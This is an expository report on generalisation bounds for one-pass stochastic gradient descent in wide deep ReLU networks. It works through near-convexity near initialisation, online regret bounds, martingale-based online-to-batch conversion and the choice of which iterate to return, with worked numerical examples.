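# Generalisation bounds for SGD on wide neural networks from near-linearity at initialisation and online-to-batch conversion

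## The problem and the shape of the argument

A neural network is a function with many adjustable coefficients, called weights. Training searches for weights that make the function agree with a set of labelled examples. A generalisation bound is a theorem that gives an upper limit on the trained function's error on examples outside that set. Roughly speaking, the classical bounds need more examples than weights, but most modern networks have far more weights than examples.

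One family of results gets round this problem using a property of very wide networks. As long as the weights stay close to their random starting values, the network's output is almost linear in the weights, though still non-linear in the input. Training such a network is then much like fitting a linear model, for which the theory is well understood. This report covers the version of the argument for stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual training algorithm, which adjusts the weights using one or a few examples at a time. The argument's two other ingredients come from online learning, the study of algorithms that predict a sequence of examples one by one.

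### The learning setting

The task is binary classification. An example is a pair (x, y), where x is a unit vector and the label y is either +1 or −1. The n training examples come independently from a single unknown distribution, and so do the future examples on which the network's accuracy matters.

The network has L layers, each hidden layer with m units. The number m is the width. In the form that Cao and Gu (2019), in *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Wide and Deep Neural Networks*, use, its output is

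f(W, x) = √m · W⁽ᴸ⁾ σ(W⁽ᴸ⁻¹⁾ σ( … σ(W⁽¹⁾ x) … )),

where W⁽¹⁾, …, W⁽ᴸ⁾ are the weight matrices, W stands for all of them together, and σ(z) = max{0, z} is the ReLU function, applied to each coordinate. The sign of f(W, x) is the predicted label. The product z = y · f(W, x) is therefore positive when the prediction is right and negative when it is wrong, and its size reflects how decisively. A loss function ℓ turns z into a penalty. Cao and Gu use the logistic loss, ℓ(z) = log(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which is close to zero for large positive z and grows about linearly as z becomes negative.

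The training loss is the average of ℓ(yᵢ · f(W, xᵢ)) over the n training examples. The risk is the expected loss on a fresh example from the distribution. We can't compute the risk because the distribution is unknown. A small risk also guarantees few mistakes, because the logistic loss ℓ(z) is at least log 2 whenever z ≤ 0. The probability of a wrong label is therefore at most the risk divided by log 2, or about 1.44 times the risk.

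Training starts from random weights W₁. Their entries are independent Gaussian numbers with mean zero and variance 2/m (1/m in the last layer), which keeps the output at a size of order one however wide the network is. At step t the algorithm takes the example (xₜ, yₜ), forms the loss ℓₜ(W) = ℓ(yₜ · f(W, xₜ)), and moves against its gradient:

Wₜ₊₁ = Wₜ − η ∇ℓₜ(Wₜ).

Here η is the step size, and each weight vector Wₜ is an iterate. The algorithm is one-pass SGD, which uses each example for exactly one update, so n examples give n steps. It then returns one of W₁, …, Wₙ, chosen uniformly at random. A practitioner would normally go over the data many times and keep the last iterate. The random choice helps the mathematical analysis because it makes the expected risk of the output equal to the average risk of the iterates.

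With the factor √m in front, the gradient of f with respect to the weights has norm of order √m, and the weights need to move only a distance of order 1/√m to change the output appreciably. We rescale the weights by √m to remove both factors. The gradient then has norm of order one, and R denotes the distance the rescaled weights may move.

### What a generalisation bound asserts

Most generalisation bounds share one form, which Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, write out before criticising it. With high probability over the draw of the training set,

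risk ≤ training loss + complexity term.

A bound is vacuous if it promises nothing better than guessing labels at random.

The classical way to get a complexity term is uniform convergence, which *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains plainly. The relevant class contains every function that the network can compute with some setting of its weights. If the training error is within ε of the true error for every function in the class at once, then it is within ε for whichever function the algorithm returns, so there is no need to analyse the algorithm. The size of ε depends on how flexible the class is. For two-label problems, the standard measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. The gap between training error and true error is then at most of order √(VC dimension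 / n).

For ReLU networks, the VC dimension is at least comparable to the number of weights. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, proved that with p weights and L layers it is at most of order p L log p, and that some networks come very close to this. The bound is therefore informative only when n is several times larger than p. An experiment described below uses 1,649,402 weights and 50,000 examples. Even without the factor L log p and with all constants set to one, the square root of p/n is about 5.7, which is uninformative as a bound on an error rate because error rates cannot exceed 1.

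Better proofs of the same kind will not fix this. Gastpar and colleagues considered any procedure that estimates the true error using only the function class, the training set and the learned function. If the training set is no larger than half the VC dimension, every such procedure is off by at least about 1/8 for some combinations of algorithm and distribution, and these combinations are not rare. They conclude that a tight bound in this regime needs assumptions about the learning algorithm or the distribution. They add that the theorem can be read in other ways, and that it is debatable which published bounds it covers.

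PAC-Bayes bounds are another alternative to studying SGD directly. They grow with a trained model's distance from a prior preference over models, whatever the number of weights. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) traces the non-vacuous ones back to Dziugaite and Roy, who in 2017 obtained one for a small network on handwritten digits. According to *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025), such bounds now reach models with billions of parameters. Many of them, however, apply to a randomised or compressed version of the network rather than to the network itself. They also start from an already trained model, so they don't explain why SGD should find a model for which the bound is small. The near-linear argument addresses that question by following SGD step by step.

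### The random-label experiment

The best-known evidence that the classical account was incomplete is an experiment by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They trained a small version of the Inception image network, with 1,649,402 parameters, on CIFAR10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes. Then they replaced every training label with a random one and trained the same architecture again with the same SGD settings.

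| Training labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| True | 100% | 85.75% |
| Random | 100% | 9.78% |

Both rows are for runs without data augmentation or weight decay, two common ways to reduce overfitting. With ten classes, 9.78% is about what guessing achieves. The network memorised 50,000 arbitrary labels, which took only a small constant factor longer than fitting the true ones. When the researchers corrupted only a fraction of the labels, the network still fitted every label, and the test error rose steadily with the fraction corrupted.

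A bound on the gap between training and test error that depends only on the architecture, the number of examples and the settings of SGD is the same for both runs, because these are identical. The gap with random labels is about 90 percentage points, so the bound must be at least that large for the run with true labels too, where the actual gap was about 14. A useful bound must therefore depend on the labels.

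This rules out Rademacher complexity and uniform stability as well as the VC dimension. Rademacher complexity, a finer measure of flexibility, is the average degree to which the best function in a class can match random ±1 labels. The experiment tests nearly the same thing, and its result suggests a value close to the maximum of 1. Uniform stability measures how much replacing one training example can change the trained model's loss. It is a worst-case property of the algorithm and does not depend on the labels either. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a network need not be very large to memorise its data: a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n points in d dimensions. For 50,000 images cropped to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, that is about 102,000 weights.

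The experiment does not carry over directly to one-pass SGD, because its networks went through the training set many times, and memorising is much harder for an algorithm that sees each example only once. But its lesson about labels still applies, because no algorithm can predict coin-flip labels on fresh examples better than half the time. Any valid bound on the error of one-pass SGD must therefore be at least one half on such data, and it can be small on real data only if it includes a term that depends on how the labels relate to the inputs.

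### Convex, Lipschitz and smooth losses

The argument below relies mainly on three properties of the loss ℓ. Each concerns ℓ as a function of the single number z and does not involve the network. In the inequalities below, a and b are any two values of z.

A loss is convex if it lies above each of its tangent lines:

ℓ(b) ≥ ℓ(a) + ℓ′(a)(b − a).

The logistic loss, for example, has value 0.693 and slope −1/2 at z = 0. Its tangent line there falls to −0.307 at z = 2, where the loss itself is 0.127. Convexity matters for optimisation because the loss never falls below its tangent line, so its value and slope at one point give a lower bound on the loss at every other point.

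A loss is Lipschitz with constant ρ if its slope never exceeds ρ in size, or, in a form that also covers functions with corners,

|ℓ(b) − ℓ(a)| ≤ ρ |b − a|.

The hinge loss, max{0, 1 − z}, satisfies this with ρ = 1, since its slope is −1 for z < 1 and 0 for z > 1. The bounded slope limits how much one example can change the weights, however badly it is misclassified.

A loss is smooth with constant β if its slope changes at a bounded rate:

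|ℓ′(b) − ℓ′(a)| ≤ β |b − a|.

For the squared loss (1 − z)², which equals (y − f)² when y is ±1, the slope is 2(z − 1) and β = 2. A convex loss never falls below its tangent line at a point a, and if it is also smooth, it is at most (β/2)(b − a)² above that line at any other point b. This literature also calls an activation function smooth if it has no corners. ReLU has a corner at zero, so a ReLU network can have a smooth loss and a non-smooth activation.

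All three example losses are convex, but they differ in the other two respects:

| Loss | Formula | Lipschitz | Smooth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | log(1 + e⁻ᶻ) | yes, ρ = 1 | yes, β = 1/4 |
| Hinge | max{0, 1 − z} | yes, ρ = 1 | no, the slope jumps at z = 1 |
| Squared | (1 − z)² | no, the slope grows without limit | yes, β = 2 |

The difficulty with neural networks is that a loss that is convex in z need not be convex in the weights W. It is convex in W if f is linear in W, but a network multiplies weights from different layers together, which can destroy convexity. For example, suppose f = w₁w₂x with x = 1, y = 1 and the squared loss. The weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both give a loss of 0, but their midpoint (0, 0) gives a loss of 1. If the loss were convex in the weights, its value at the midpoint would be at most the average of the losses at the two endpoints, which is 0.

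### The argument in three steps

Near-linearity repairs the convexity. In a wide network near its random start, replacing f by its first-order Taylor expansion in the weights introduces only a small linearisation error. A convex loss of an almost linear function is almost convex: for any two weight vectors W and W′ in the region,

ℓₜ(W′) ≥ ℓₜ(W) + ⟨∇ℓₜ(W), W′ − W⟩ − ε,

which is the tangent-line inequality, now in the weights, with a small allowance ε. The slope of the loss multiplies the linearisation error on its way into ε, so a Lipschitz loss keeps the allowance under control. The width must be large enough for the near-linear region to contain every iterate, and much of the technical labour goes into showing that it does.

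Almost-convexity then gives a regret bound. Regret is the algorithm's total loss, with each iterate evaluated on the next example before the update, minus the total loss of a fixed weight vector W*, the comparator. Setting W = Wₜ and W′ = W* in the inequality shows that whenever the iterate's loss exceeds the comparator's by more than ε, a small enough step against the gradient brings the weights closer to W*. The distance to W* starts at no more than R, which limits how often this can happen. For a Lipschitz loss and a well-chosen step size, the regret per example is at most ε plus a term of order R/√n.

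Online-to-batch conversion extends the argument to unseen data, using the independence of the examples. The iterate Wₜ depends only on the random start and the first t − 1 examples, so it is independent of (xₜ, yₜ), and its loss on that example is an unbiased estimate of its risk. Averaging over all n steps turns a bound on the algorithm's running loss into a bound on the risk of a randomly chosen iterate. The number of weights is not used as a measure of complexity, because the argument covers only the n iterates that SGD visits, not all the functions that the network could compute.

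Cao and Gu combine these steps for deep ReLU networks. Earlier results of this type had covered only two-layer networks or had compared the network with narrower classes of functions. Their theorem bounds the error rate by a multiple of the lowest training loss in a reference class, plus terms that shrink like 1/√n. The reference class consists of functions that are linear in the network's gradient at initialisation and whose weights are within distance R of their initial values. The bound is small if some function in the class fits the labels well with a modest R. On random labels, either the fit is poor or R has to be large.

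They prove the theorem for the logistic loss and state that it also holds for most convex Lipschitz losses, including the hinge loss. In a remark, they suggest that whenever ℓ is convex, Lipschitz or smooth, the loss nearly has the same property as a function of the weights near initialisation, and that standard online analysis should then cover most losses used in practice. This proposes a method but leaves the details to be worked out for each loss. The squared loss, which is not Lipschitz, is the obvious test. *Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) obtains sharp bounds for it in deep networks with smooth activations, but takes a different approach. It shows that the trained network stays close to a linear method with fixed features, and its SGD draws repeatedly from a fixed training set, so an example can come up more than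 once.

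## Regret of online gradient descent on convex losses

The regret bound for gradient descent concerns a sequence of choices, each made before its loss is known. It involves no network or probability, and its proof takes about four lines. Later sections apply it to networks, where w below is the rescaled weight vector W and the comparator u is W*.

### The online protocol

The algorithm runs for n rounds. In round t it holds a vector wₜ, receives a loss function ℓₜ, incurs the loss ℓₜ(wₜ), and chooses wₜ₊₁ for the next round. Zinkevich (2003), in *Online Convex Programming and Generalized Infinitesimal Gradient Ascent*, introduced an algorithm for this problem with convex losses. One of his examples is deciding what a factory should produce before knowing what the goods are worth. Orabona (2019), in the textbook *Online Learning*, traces the framework to work by Gordon in 1999.

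The protocol makes no assumption about where the losses come from. They may be random, they may drift over time, or an adversary who knows the algorithm may choose each one to do as much damage as possible. No algorithm can promise a small total loss under these conditions, because the adversary can make every choice expensive. The algorithm can only promise a small regret against a fixed comparator u:

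regret(u) = Σₜ ℓₜ(wₜ) − Σₜ ℓₜ(u).

The algorithm does not require u as an input. It succeeds if the regret grows more slowly than n, since the average regret per round then tends to zero.

Online gradient descent starts at some w₁ and takes a step of fixed size η against the latest gradient:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η gₜ, where gₜ = ∇ℓₜ(wₜ).

If ℓₜ is the loss on the t-th training example, this is exactly one-pass SGD.

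Online gradient descent uses only the latest loss for each update, even though all the earlier ones are available. The more obvious strategy of always choosing the point with the lowest total loss so far can do much worse, as an example from Orabona shows. Let w be a number between −1 and 1, and let the losses be −0.5w, w, −w, w, −w and so on. The best point so far alternates between 1 and −1, and each choice incurs a loss of 1, the largest possible, in the next round. Starting from 0, this strategy has a total loss of 9,999 over 10,000 rounds, while a player who stays at 0 has a total loss of 0. Gradient descent from 0 with η = 0.01 alternates between 0.005 and −0.005 and has a total loss of about 50.

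### Deriving the bound

The proof follows the squared distance from the iterate to the comparator. Write ‖v‖ for the length of a vector v and ⟨a, b⟩ for the inner product of a and b. Substituting the update rule and expanding the square gives

‖wₜ₊₁ − u‖² = ‖wₜ − u‖² − 2η⟨gₜ, wₜ − u⟩ + η²‖gₜ‖².

This is an identity, true for any vector gₜ. Convexity enters next. The tangent-line inequality at wₜ, evaluated at u, is ℓₜ(u) ≥ ℓₜ(wₜ) + ⟨gₜ, u − wₜ⟩, which rearranges to

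⟨gₜ, wₜ − u⟩ ≥ ℓₜ(wₜ) − ℓₜ(u).

The inner product is therefore at least as large as the regret of round t. Now suppose that no gradient is longer than G. Putting both facts into the identity gives

‖wₜ₊₁ − u‖² ≤ ‖wₜ − u‖² − 2η[ℓₜ(wₜ) − ℓₜ(u)] + η²G².

Whenever the algorithm's loss exceeds that of the comparator u by more than ηG²/2, the step brings the algorithm closer to u. With G = 1 and η = 0.01, an excess of 0.105 reduces the squared distance by at least 0.002. If the algorithm starts at distance 1 from u, such a reduction can happen at most 500 times in a row, because the squared distance cannot become negative.

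Dividing by 2η and summing over all n rounds turns this observation into a bound. The distances telescope: each one appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, except the first and the last. Let D = ‖w₁ − u‖ be the starting distance. Then

regret(u) + ‖wₙ₊₁ − u‖²/(2η) ≤ D²/(2η) + ηG²n/2.

The second term on the left is never negative, so most presentations drop it and keep only the bound on the regret. Orabona points out that some advanced proofs need this term. It matters a great deal for wide networks.

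The proof uses convexity once, to bound a difference of losses by an inner product, and the gradient bound once, to control the squared step length. It doesn't require the losses to be smooth or even differentiable, because any vector that satisfies the tangent-line inequality can replace the gradient. The proof therefore covers the hinge loss, which isn't differentiable at its corner.

The bound also does not depend on the number of coordinates of w, so a model with a billion weights has the same bound as a model with ten if D and G are the same. Model size can still affect the bound indirectly, by changing the distance to a good comparator and the length of the gradients.

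### Choosing the step size

A small η makes D²/(2η) large because the algorithm takes a long time to reach u, while a large η makes ηG²n/2 large because the algorithm moves too far after each loss. The alternating example above shows that the algorithm can incur the regret in the second term. It starts at u = 0, so D = 0, and its loss of about 50 comes entirely from these large moves. The bound is also about 50.

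The two terms are equal when η = D/(G√n), and the bound is then

regret(u) ≤ DG√n.

Take D = G = 1 and n = 10,000, so that η = 0.01. Each term of the regret bound is then 50, so the regret is at most 100 and the average regret is at most 0.01. Halving the bound on the average takes four times as many rounds. Orabona proves that no algorithm can improve on DG√n by more than a constant factor if the losses are arbitrary convex functions with gradients of length at most G. Faster rates are possible for smooth losses under further conditions.

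This choice of η depends on D, and so on a comparator that is unknown in advance. The bound still holds for every u, whatever the step size. In the same run with η = 0.01, a comparator at distance 2 gives a regret bound of 200 + 50 = 250, or 0.025 per round. Tuning η for that comparator would have given 0.02 per round, so misjudging the distance by a factor of two raises the bound by 25%.

Cao and Gu use essentially this step size. In rescaled units, theirs is a small constant times R/√n, where R is the largest distance from the starting point to any comparator they consider. The logistic loss has slope at most 1 and the network's rescaled gradient has norm of order one, so G is also of order one, apart from its dependence on depth.

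### Losses that are only almost convex

For a wide network the tangent-line inequality holds only up to the allowance ε, so the inner product can fall short of the round's regret, but by no more than ε. Every other line of the derivation stays as it was, and the sum becomes

regret(u) + ‖wₙ₊₁ − u‖²/(2η) ≤ D²/(2η) + ηG²n/2 + nε.

The average regret rises by at most ε. In the example, ε = 0.001 moves the bound from 0.01 to 0.011. Unlike the other two terms, this one does not shrink over time if ε is fixed. The average regret may then never fall below ε, however long the algorithm runs, so a rate of 1/√n requires ε to shrink like 1/√n too. Cao and Gu choose their constants so that each of the three terms on the right is at most nε, which bounds the regret by 3nε.

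Gradient descent is not special in this respect. Chen, Minasyan and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Regret Bounds for Deep Online Learning and Control*, show that any algorithm with a regret bound for convex losses can handle almost convex ones at the same price. Their device is to give the algorithm the tangent

hₜ(w) = ℓₜ(wₜ) + ⟨gₜ, w − wₜ⟩

in place of the true loss. This function is linear and hence convex, so the algorithm's usual guarantee applies to it. At wₜ it equals the true loss, and at u it exceeds the true loss by at most ε. The regret on the true losses is therefore at most the regret on the tangents plus nε. For gradient descent the substitution changes nothing, because hₜ and ℓₜ have the same gradient at wₜ.

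The result extends the analysis of wide networks to methods such as AdaGrad, which adjusts its step sizes based on past gradients. Chen and colleagues also mention Adam, but that example is doubtful because the reduction only extends guarantees that a method already has for convex losses, and Orabona notes that Adam fails on some sequences of these losses.

### Two limits on how far the iterates travel

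The derivation applies the almost-convexity inequality between each iterate and u, so the iterates and u must all lie in the region around the starting weights where the inequality holds. This requires a separate proof that the iterates stay in that region.

The simplest bound adds up step lengths. Each step has length at most ηG, so after n steps the iterate is at most ηGn from its starting point, which is 0.01 × 10,000 = 100 in the example. With the tuned step size the bound is D√n, which keeps growing with the number of examples even though the comparator is only D from the starting point. The bound allows for the worst case, in which all 10,000 steps point in the same direction.

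The leftover distance term gives a much better limit. Moving the regret to the right-hand side of the bound for convex losses and multiplying by 2η gives

‖wₙ₊₁ − u‖² ≤ D² + η²G²n + 2η Σₜ ℓₜ(u) − 2η Σₜ ℓₜ(wₜ).

If the losses are never negative, as with the logistic, hinge and squared losses, the bound still holds without the last term. Suppose the comparator's mean loss in the example is 0.01, so its total loss is 100. The right-hand side is then at most 1 + 1 + 2 = 4, so the last iterate lies within 2 of the comparator and therefore within 3 of the starting point. Summing the step lengths gave a bound of 100 on that last distance. The same holds for every earlier iterate, because stopping sooner only makes the right-hand side smaller.

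The difference comes from convexity, which the first calculation does not use. A step can take the iterate further from u only if the algorithm's loss in that round is less than ηG²/2 above the comparator's. To move far from u, the iterate needs many rounds in which the algorithm's loss is clearly lower than u's, but it can't be much lower when u's losses are already close to zero.

The second limit thus depends on the comparator's mean loss. If that loss were 0.5 instead of 0.01, the squared distance could reach 102, a distance of about 10. More generally, with the tuned step size, the squared distance is at most 2D² plus 2(D/G)√n times the comparator's mean loss. The distance stays bounded as n grows if the mean loss shrinks like 1/√n. If the mean loss stays fixed, the limit on the distance grows like the fourth root of n, still much slower than the √n growth of the limit from adding up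 steps.

Almost-convexity adds 2ηnε to the limit on the squared distance. In the original example, ε = 0.01 raises that limit from 4 to 6, and the limit on the distance from 2 to about 2.4. The inequality behind the limit holds only if the iterates stay close, but the limit on wₜ₊₁ uses it only at w₁, …, wₜ. The argument can therefore proceed by induction, provided that whenever w₁, …, wₜ are in the region, the limit places wₜ₊₁ there too.

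For a network, the distance travelled largely determines the width the proof requires, because the almost convex region grows very slowly with width. In Cao and Gu's proof, for a fixed ε and ignoring logarithms, the region's radius in rescaled units grows like the eighth root of the width, so doubling the distance the iterates might travel multiplies the required width by 256. Their proof discards the leftover term and adds up step lengths to bound the distance, which leads to a width of order ε⁻¹⁴.

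One can also force the iterates to stay close to the starting point. Chen and colleagues project the weights back onto a ball around it whenever a step would leave the ball. Projection never increases the distance to a comparator inside the ball, so the regret bound still holds. For deep ReLU networks, they need a width of order ε⁻⁶ to reach an average regret of ε. Unlike ordinary SGD, the algorithm has a projection step, and the user must fix the radius in advance.

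Ji and Telgarsky (2019), in *Polylogarithmic width suffices for gradient descent to achieve arbitrarily small test error*, leave the algorithm unchanged and keep the distance term in the bound. Using this term and a special property of the logistic loss, they show that the width of a two-layer ReLU network needs to grow only as a power of log n if some function of the tangent features separates the two classes with a fixed margin.

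## From regret to error on unseen data

The regret bound concerns losses the algorithm has already incurred on n particular examples. Online-to-batch conversion turns it into a bound on risk. Unlike the regret bound, the conversion requires the examples to be drawn independently from one distribution.

### The next loss as an estimate of risk

The iterate wₜ is independent of the example (xₜ, yₜ) on which one-pass SGD evaluates it. Given the past, meaning the random start and the first t − 1 examples, its expected loss on that example is therefore its risk:

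E[ℓₜ(wₜ) | the past] = risk(wₜ).

A single loss is a very noisy estimate of risk, but the average of n losses is much less noisy. The training loss of the final weights is not a reliable estimate of their risk, because those weights depend on every training example. In the random-label experiment, the training error fell to zero while the true error was about 90%. The error during the first pass, measured on each image before the network had trained on it, would also have been about 90%.

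Taking expectations and averaging over the n steps gives the simplest form of the conversion. For convex losses and a comparator u fixed in advance,

expected average risk of the iterates = expected average running loss ≤ risk(u) + DG/√n.

With D = G = 1 and n = 10,000, the expected average risk of the iterates is at most 0.01 above the risk of u. The expectation is over all training sets the distribution could have produced, so an unlucky one could give a much worse result.

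### A bound that holds with high probability

Let dₜ = risk(wₜ) − ℓₜ(wₜ) be the error of the estimate at step t. These errors are not independent, since wₜ depends on the earlier examples, so the usual bounds for sums of independent variables do not apply. But each dₜ has mean zero given the past, however SGD used the earlier examples to arrive at wₜ. The running total d₁ + … + dₜ is therefore a martingale, a random process whose expected next value, given everything so far, is its present value. The standard example is a gambler's winnings in a fair game, where the gambler can set each stake after seeing the earlier results but cannot make the next bet favourable.

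Suppose that all losses lie between 0 and 1, so that dₜ lies between −1 and 1. Any mean-zero variable d in that range satisfies E[exp(λd)] ≤ exp(λ²/2) for every λ > 0. This applies to each dₜ given the past. Write exp(λ Σₜ dₜ) as a product of n factors and take the expectation of the last factor first, then of the one before it, and so on. Each contributes at most exp(λ²/2), so

E[exp(λ Σₜ dₜ)] ≤ exp(nλ²/2).

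By Markov's inequality, a non-negative variable reaches a times its mean with probability at most 1/a. Hence

P(Σₜ dₜ ≥ s) ≤ exp(nλ²/2 − λs).

The best choice is λ = s/n, which makes the right-hand side exp(−s²/(2n)). Setting this equal to δ and solving for s gives the Azuma-Hoeffding bound. With probability at least 1 − δ,

average risk of w₁, …, wₙ ≤ average running loss + √(2 ln(1/δ)/n).

This is the central lemma of *On the generalization ability of on-line learning algorithms* (Cesa-Bianchi, Conconi and Gentile, 2004), the standard reference for the conversion. For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the extra term is about 0.025. If the comparator's mean loss is 0.01, as in the last section's example, the regret bound limits the average running loss to 0.02. The average risk is then at most about 0.045 for at least 95% of training sets. A slightly more careful argument halves the extra term, because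 risk(wₜ) is constant given the past, so dₜ varies over an interval of length 1 rather than 2.

### Smaller fluctuations when the losses are small

The Azuma-Hoeffding bound allows for losses that swing between 0 and 1 at every step. An iterate with a very small risk cannot fluctuate that much: a loss in [0, 1] is at least as large as its own square, so its variance is at most its mean. Freedman's inequality, the martingale counterpart of Bernstein's inequality, takes advantage of this. In the version that *From Online to Batch Learning with Cutoff-Averaging* uses, with L for the average running loss,

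average risk ≤ L + √(2L ln(n/δ)/n) + 7 ln(n/δ)/n.

The table compares the extra terms for n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05.

| Average running loss | Extra term, Azuma-Hoeffding | Extra term, Freedman |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.024 | 0.009 |
| 0.02 | 0.024 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | 0.024 | 0.024 |
| 0.5 | 0.024 | 0.043 |

The Freedman version is worse for large losses because of its logarithm and constants, but it can give a faster rate. If L settles at a positive value, the extra term still shrinks like 1/√n. If the total running loss stays bounded as n grows, so that L shrinks like 1/n, the whole right-hand side is of order (ln n)/n.

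The Perceptron, a linear classifier, makes a limited number of mistakes on a sequence of any length when a linear rule separates the two classes with a margin. If the limit is 100, going from 10,000 examples to a million lowers the Freedman bound on the error rate from 0.023 to 0.0003, but the Azuma-Hoeffding bound only from 0.034 to 0.0025. The regret bound DG√n doesn't guarantee such a limit, because it permits a total loss that grows like √n even when the comparator's loss is zero. Proving a faster rate for networks therefore requires a better regret analysis as well as a better martingale bound.

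### A comparator chosen in hindsight

The regret bound holds for every u at once, with no probability involved. The martingale bound is about the iterates and does not mention u. Adding the two gives, with probability at least 1 − δ and for all u simultaneously,

average risk ≤ (1/n) Σₜ ℓₜ(u) + ‖w₁ − u‖²/(2ηn) + ηG²/2 + √(2 ln(1/δ)/n).

For losses that are only almost convex, the right-hand side grows by ε. We can look at the whole training set and pick the u that minimises the bound without adding a term for that choice, because u serves only as a comparison for the running loss and is never used as the predictor. Uniform convergence needs an extra term because it bounds the risk of the selected function itself. Cao and Gu can therefore state their theorem in terms of the lowest training loss in the reference class.

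The bound remains valid even though u can be chosen freely. Suppose the labels are coin flips and no predictor has a risk below 1/2. If some u within distance 47 of the start had zero loss on all 10,000 examples, then with G = 1 and a step size tuned to that distance, the bound would be 0.47 + 0.025 = 0.495, which is below 1/2. The bound holds for at least 95% of training sets, so no such u exists for those sets.

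To compare with the risk of u instead of its training loss, we can fix u before drawing the training examples, for instance as the vector with the lowest risk in the class. Its losses on those examples are then independent, so by Hoeffding's inequality their average is within about 1/√n of its risk.

### Which weights to return

So far the bound concerns an average over n iterates, but a user needs one predictor, and much of the history of the conversion is about how to get it. According to *High-Probability Risk Bounds via Sequential Predictors* (van der Hoeven, Zhivotovskiy and Cesa-Bianchi, 2023), Vapnik and Chervonenkis used the Perceptron's mistake bound to bound its expected risk. Littlestone (1989), in *From On-Line to Batch Learning*, later gave a method that runs any online algorithm, collects the hypotheses it uses, and keeps the one that does best in a separate testing phase, which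 uses up examples. In the 1990s, Helmbold and Warmuth showed that a hypothesis drawn at random from the run has a small expected risk, without needing test examples. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues then replaced this bound in expectation with the high-probability bound above.

Drawing an iterate at random works for any loss and any model, so it suits networks. However, some iterates can be bad even when the average risk is low. When losses are non-negative, at most half of the iterates can have more than twice the average risk, and at most a tenth more than ten times. An average risk of 0.045 therefore guarantees a risk below 0.09 in only half of all draws.

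Averaging removes the need to pick an iterate at random, but it requires convexity. By Jensen's inequality, the loss of an average is at most the average of the losses if the loss is convex in the quantity being averaged. The losses in this report are convex in the prediction, so averaging the outputs of all n networks is always valid, though one must store and run n networks. Averaging the weights gives a single network, but the loss must then be convex in the weights. In the earlier example with f = w₁w₂x, two weight vectors with zero loss have an average with a loss of 1. In the near-linear region, however, the loss of the average iterate w̄ is at most the average loss plus ε. This follows from setting W = w̄ and W′ = wₜ in the almost-convexity inequality and averaging over t, which makes the inner products cancel.

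Combining the iterates by majority vote does not require convexity. Dekel and Singer, in *Data-Driven Online to Batch Conversions*, prove that the vote's error rate is at most twice the average error rate of the iterates, because at least half of the iterates must be wrong whenever the majority vote is wrong.

One can also select a good iterate without a separate test set. The iterate wₜ has not been trained on the examples after step t, so its average loss on them estimates its risk. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues add a penalty that grows as fewer examples remain, and return the iterate with the lowest total. For any bounded loss, the risk of that iterate is then close to the average running loss, up to a term of order √(ln(n/δ)/n). The drawback is computation, since testing each of 10,000 distinct iterates on all later examples takes about 50 million evaluations.

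There is no general guarantee for the last iterate, which is the usual choice in practice. The final weights wₙ₊₁ have not incurred any loss, so an algorithm could hold good weights for n rounds and switch to useless ones in the last update without changing its running loss. *Information-Theoretic Framework for Understanding Modern Machine-Learning* (2025) similarly notes that, for log loss, an online bound limits the risk only on average over sample sizes, and that a bound at one particular size needs further assumptions. In practice, whether the last iterate is better than an average depends on the algorithm. The paper on cutoff averaging describes large swings in risk from one Perceptron iterate to the next, which favour averaging. For a variant that also updates on correct predictions with too small a margin, the risk typically falls steadily, and the last iterate is usually better than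 any average.

One compromise is to leave out the early iterates, which are based on little data. Dekel and Singer choose the cut-off by minimising the average loss of the remaining iterates plus a penalty for keeping few of them. In their experiments on images of digits and letters and on recordings of spoken letters, such data-driven choices consistently beat using all the iterates.

Bhaskara, Cutkosky and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Weighted Averaging*, look for a rule that is never worse than the random draw. For example, if two classifiers are right 90% and 50% of the time, we can test each on one fresh example and keep the one that gets its example right, tossing a coin if both or neither do. The expected accuracy is 78%, against 70% for a random draw. They extend this to any number of candidates, with a gain that depends on how much the candidates vary in quality. Their method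 needs independent estimates, but the running losses of a single pass are not independent. They prove that when each estimate may depend on the earlier ones, any rule that beats the uniform draw in some cases does worse in others.

### What the examples and the loss must satisfy

Independence makes the next example a fair sample of future data. Without it, the martingale argument still works, but it bounds the expected loss on the next example given the preceding ones, and this conditional expectation may differ from the risk.

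Each loss in the average must be computed on an example that the iterate has not yet used. An algorithm may reuse older examples between steps any number of times, provided that each iterate is evaluated on a new one. One-pass SGD meets this condition automatically. A second pass over the training set violates it, because every iterate has already been trained on the examples used to evaluate it.

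The loss must be bounded, and if it ranges up to C instead of 1, the Azuma-Hoeffding term grows by a factor of C. The logistic loss has no upper limit. One remedy, used by Cao and Gu, is to apply the conversion to the error count, which is 0 or 1 on each example, and use the logistic loss only to bound the number of errors during the run.

The confidence level also has to account for choosing among several runs. Someone who tries ten step sizes and keeps the run with the lowest running loss should use δ/10 for each run, which raises the extra term from 0.025 to 0.033.

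### The running loss as a certificate

The martingale argument does not use gradients, convexity or near-linearity. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (2025) states the conversion for any online algorithm, including one that predicts at random. *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* (2026) applies it outside ordinary classification, to a learner that generates several responses to each prompt. The learned policy draws one snapshot uniformly from the run and uses it for all the responses, and the bound includes the usual √(ln(1/δ)/n) term.

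It follows that we can bound the error of a network trained in one pass by counting its mistakes during training. If it misclassifies 600 of 10,000 examples, each tested just before the network trains on it, the average error rate of the iterates on unseen data is at most 6% + 2.5% = 8.5%, with 95% confidence. This holds even if the network is narrow, its weights move far from their starting values, and the optimiser has no regret bound.

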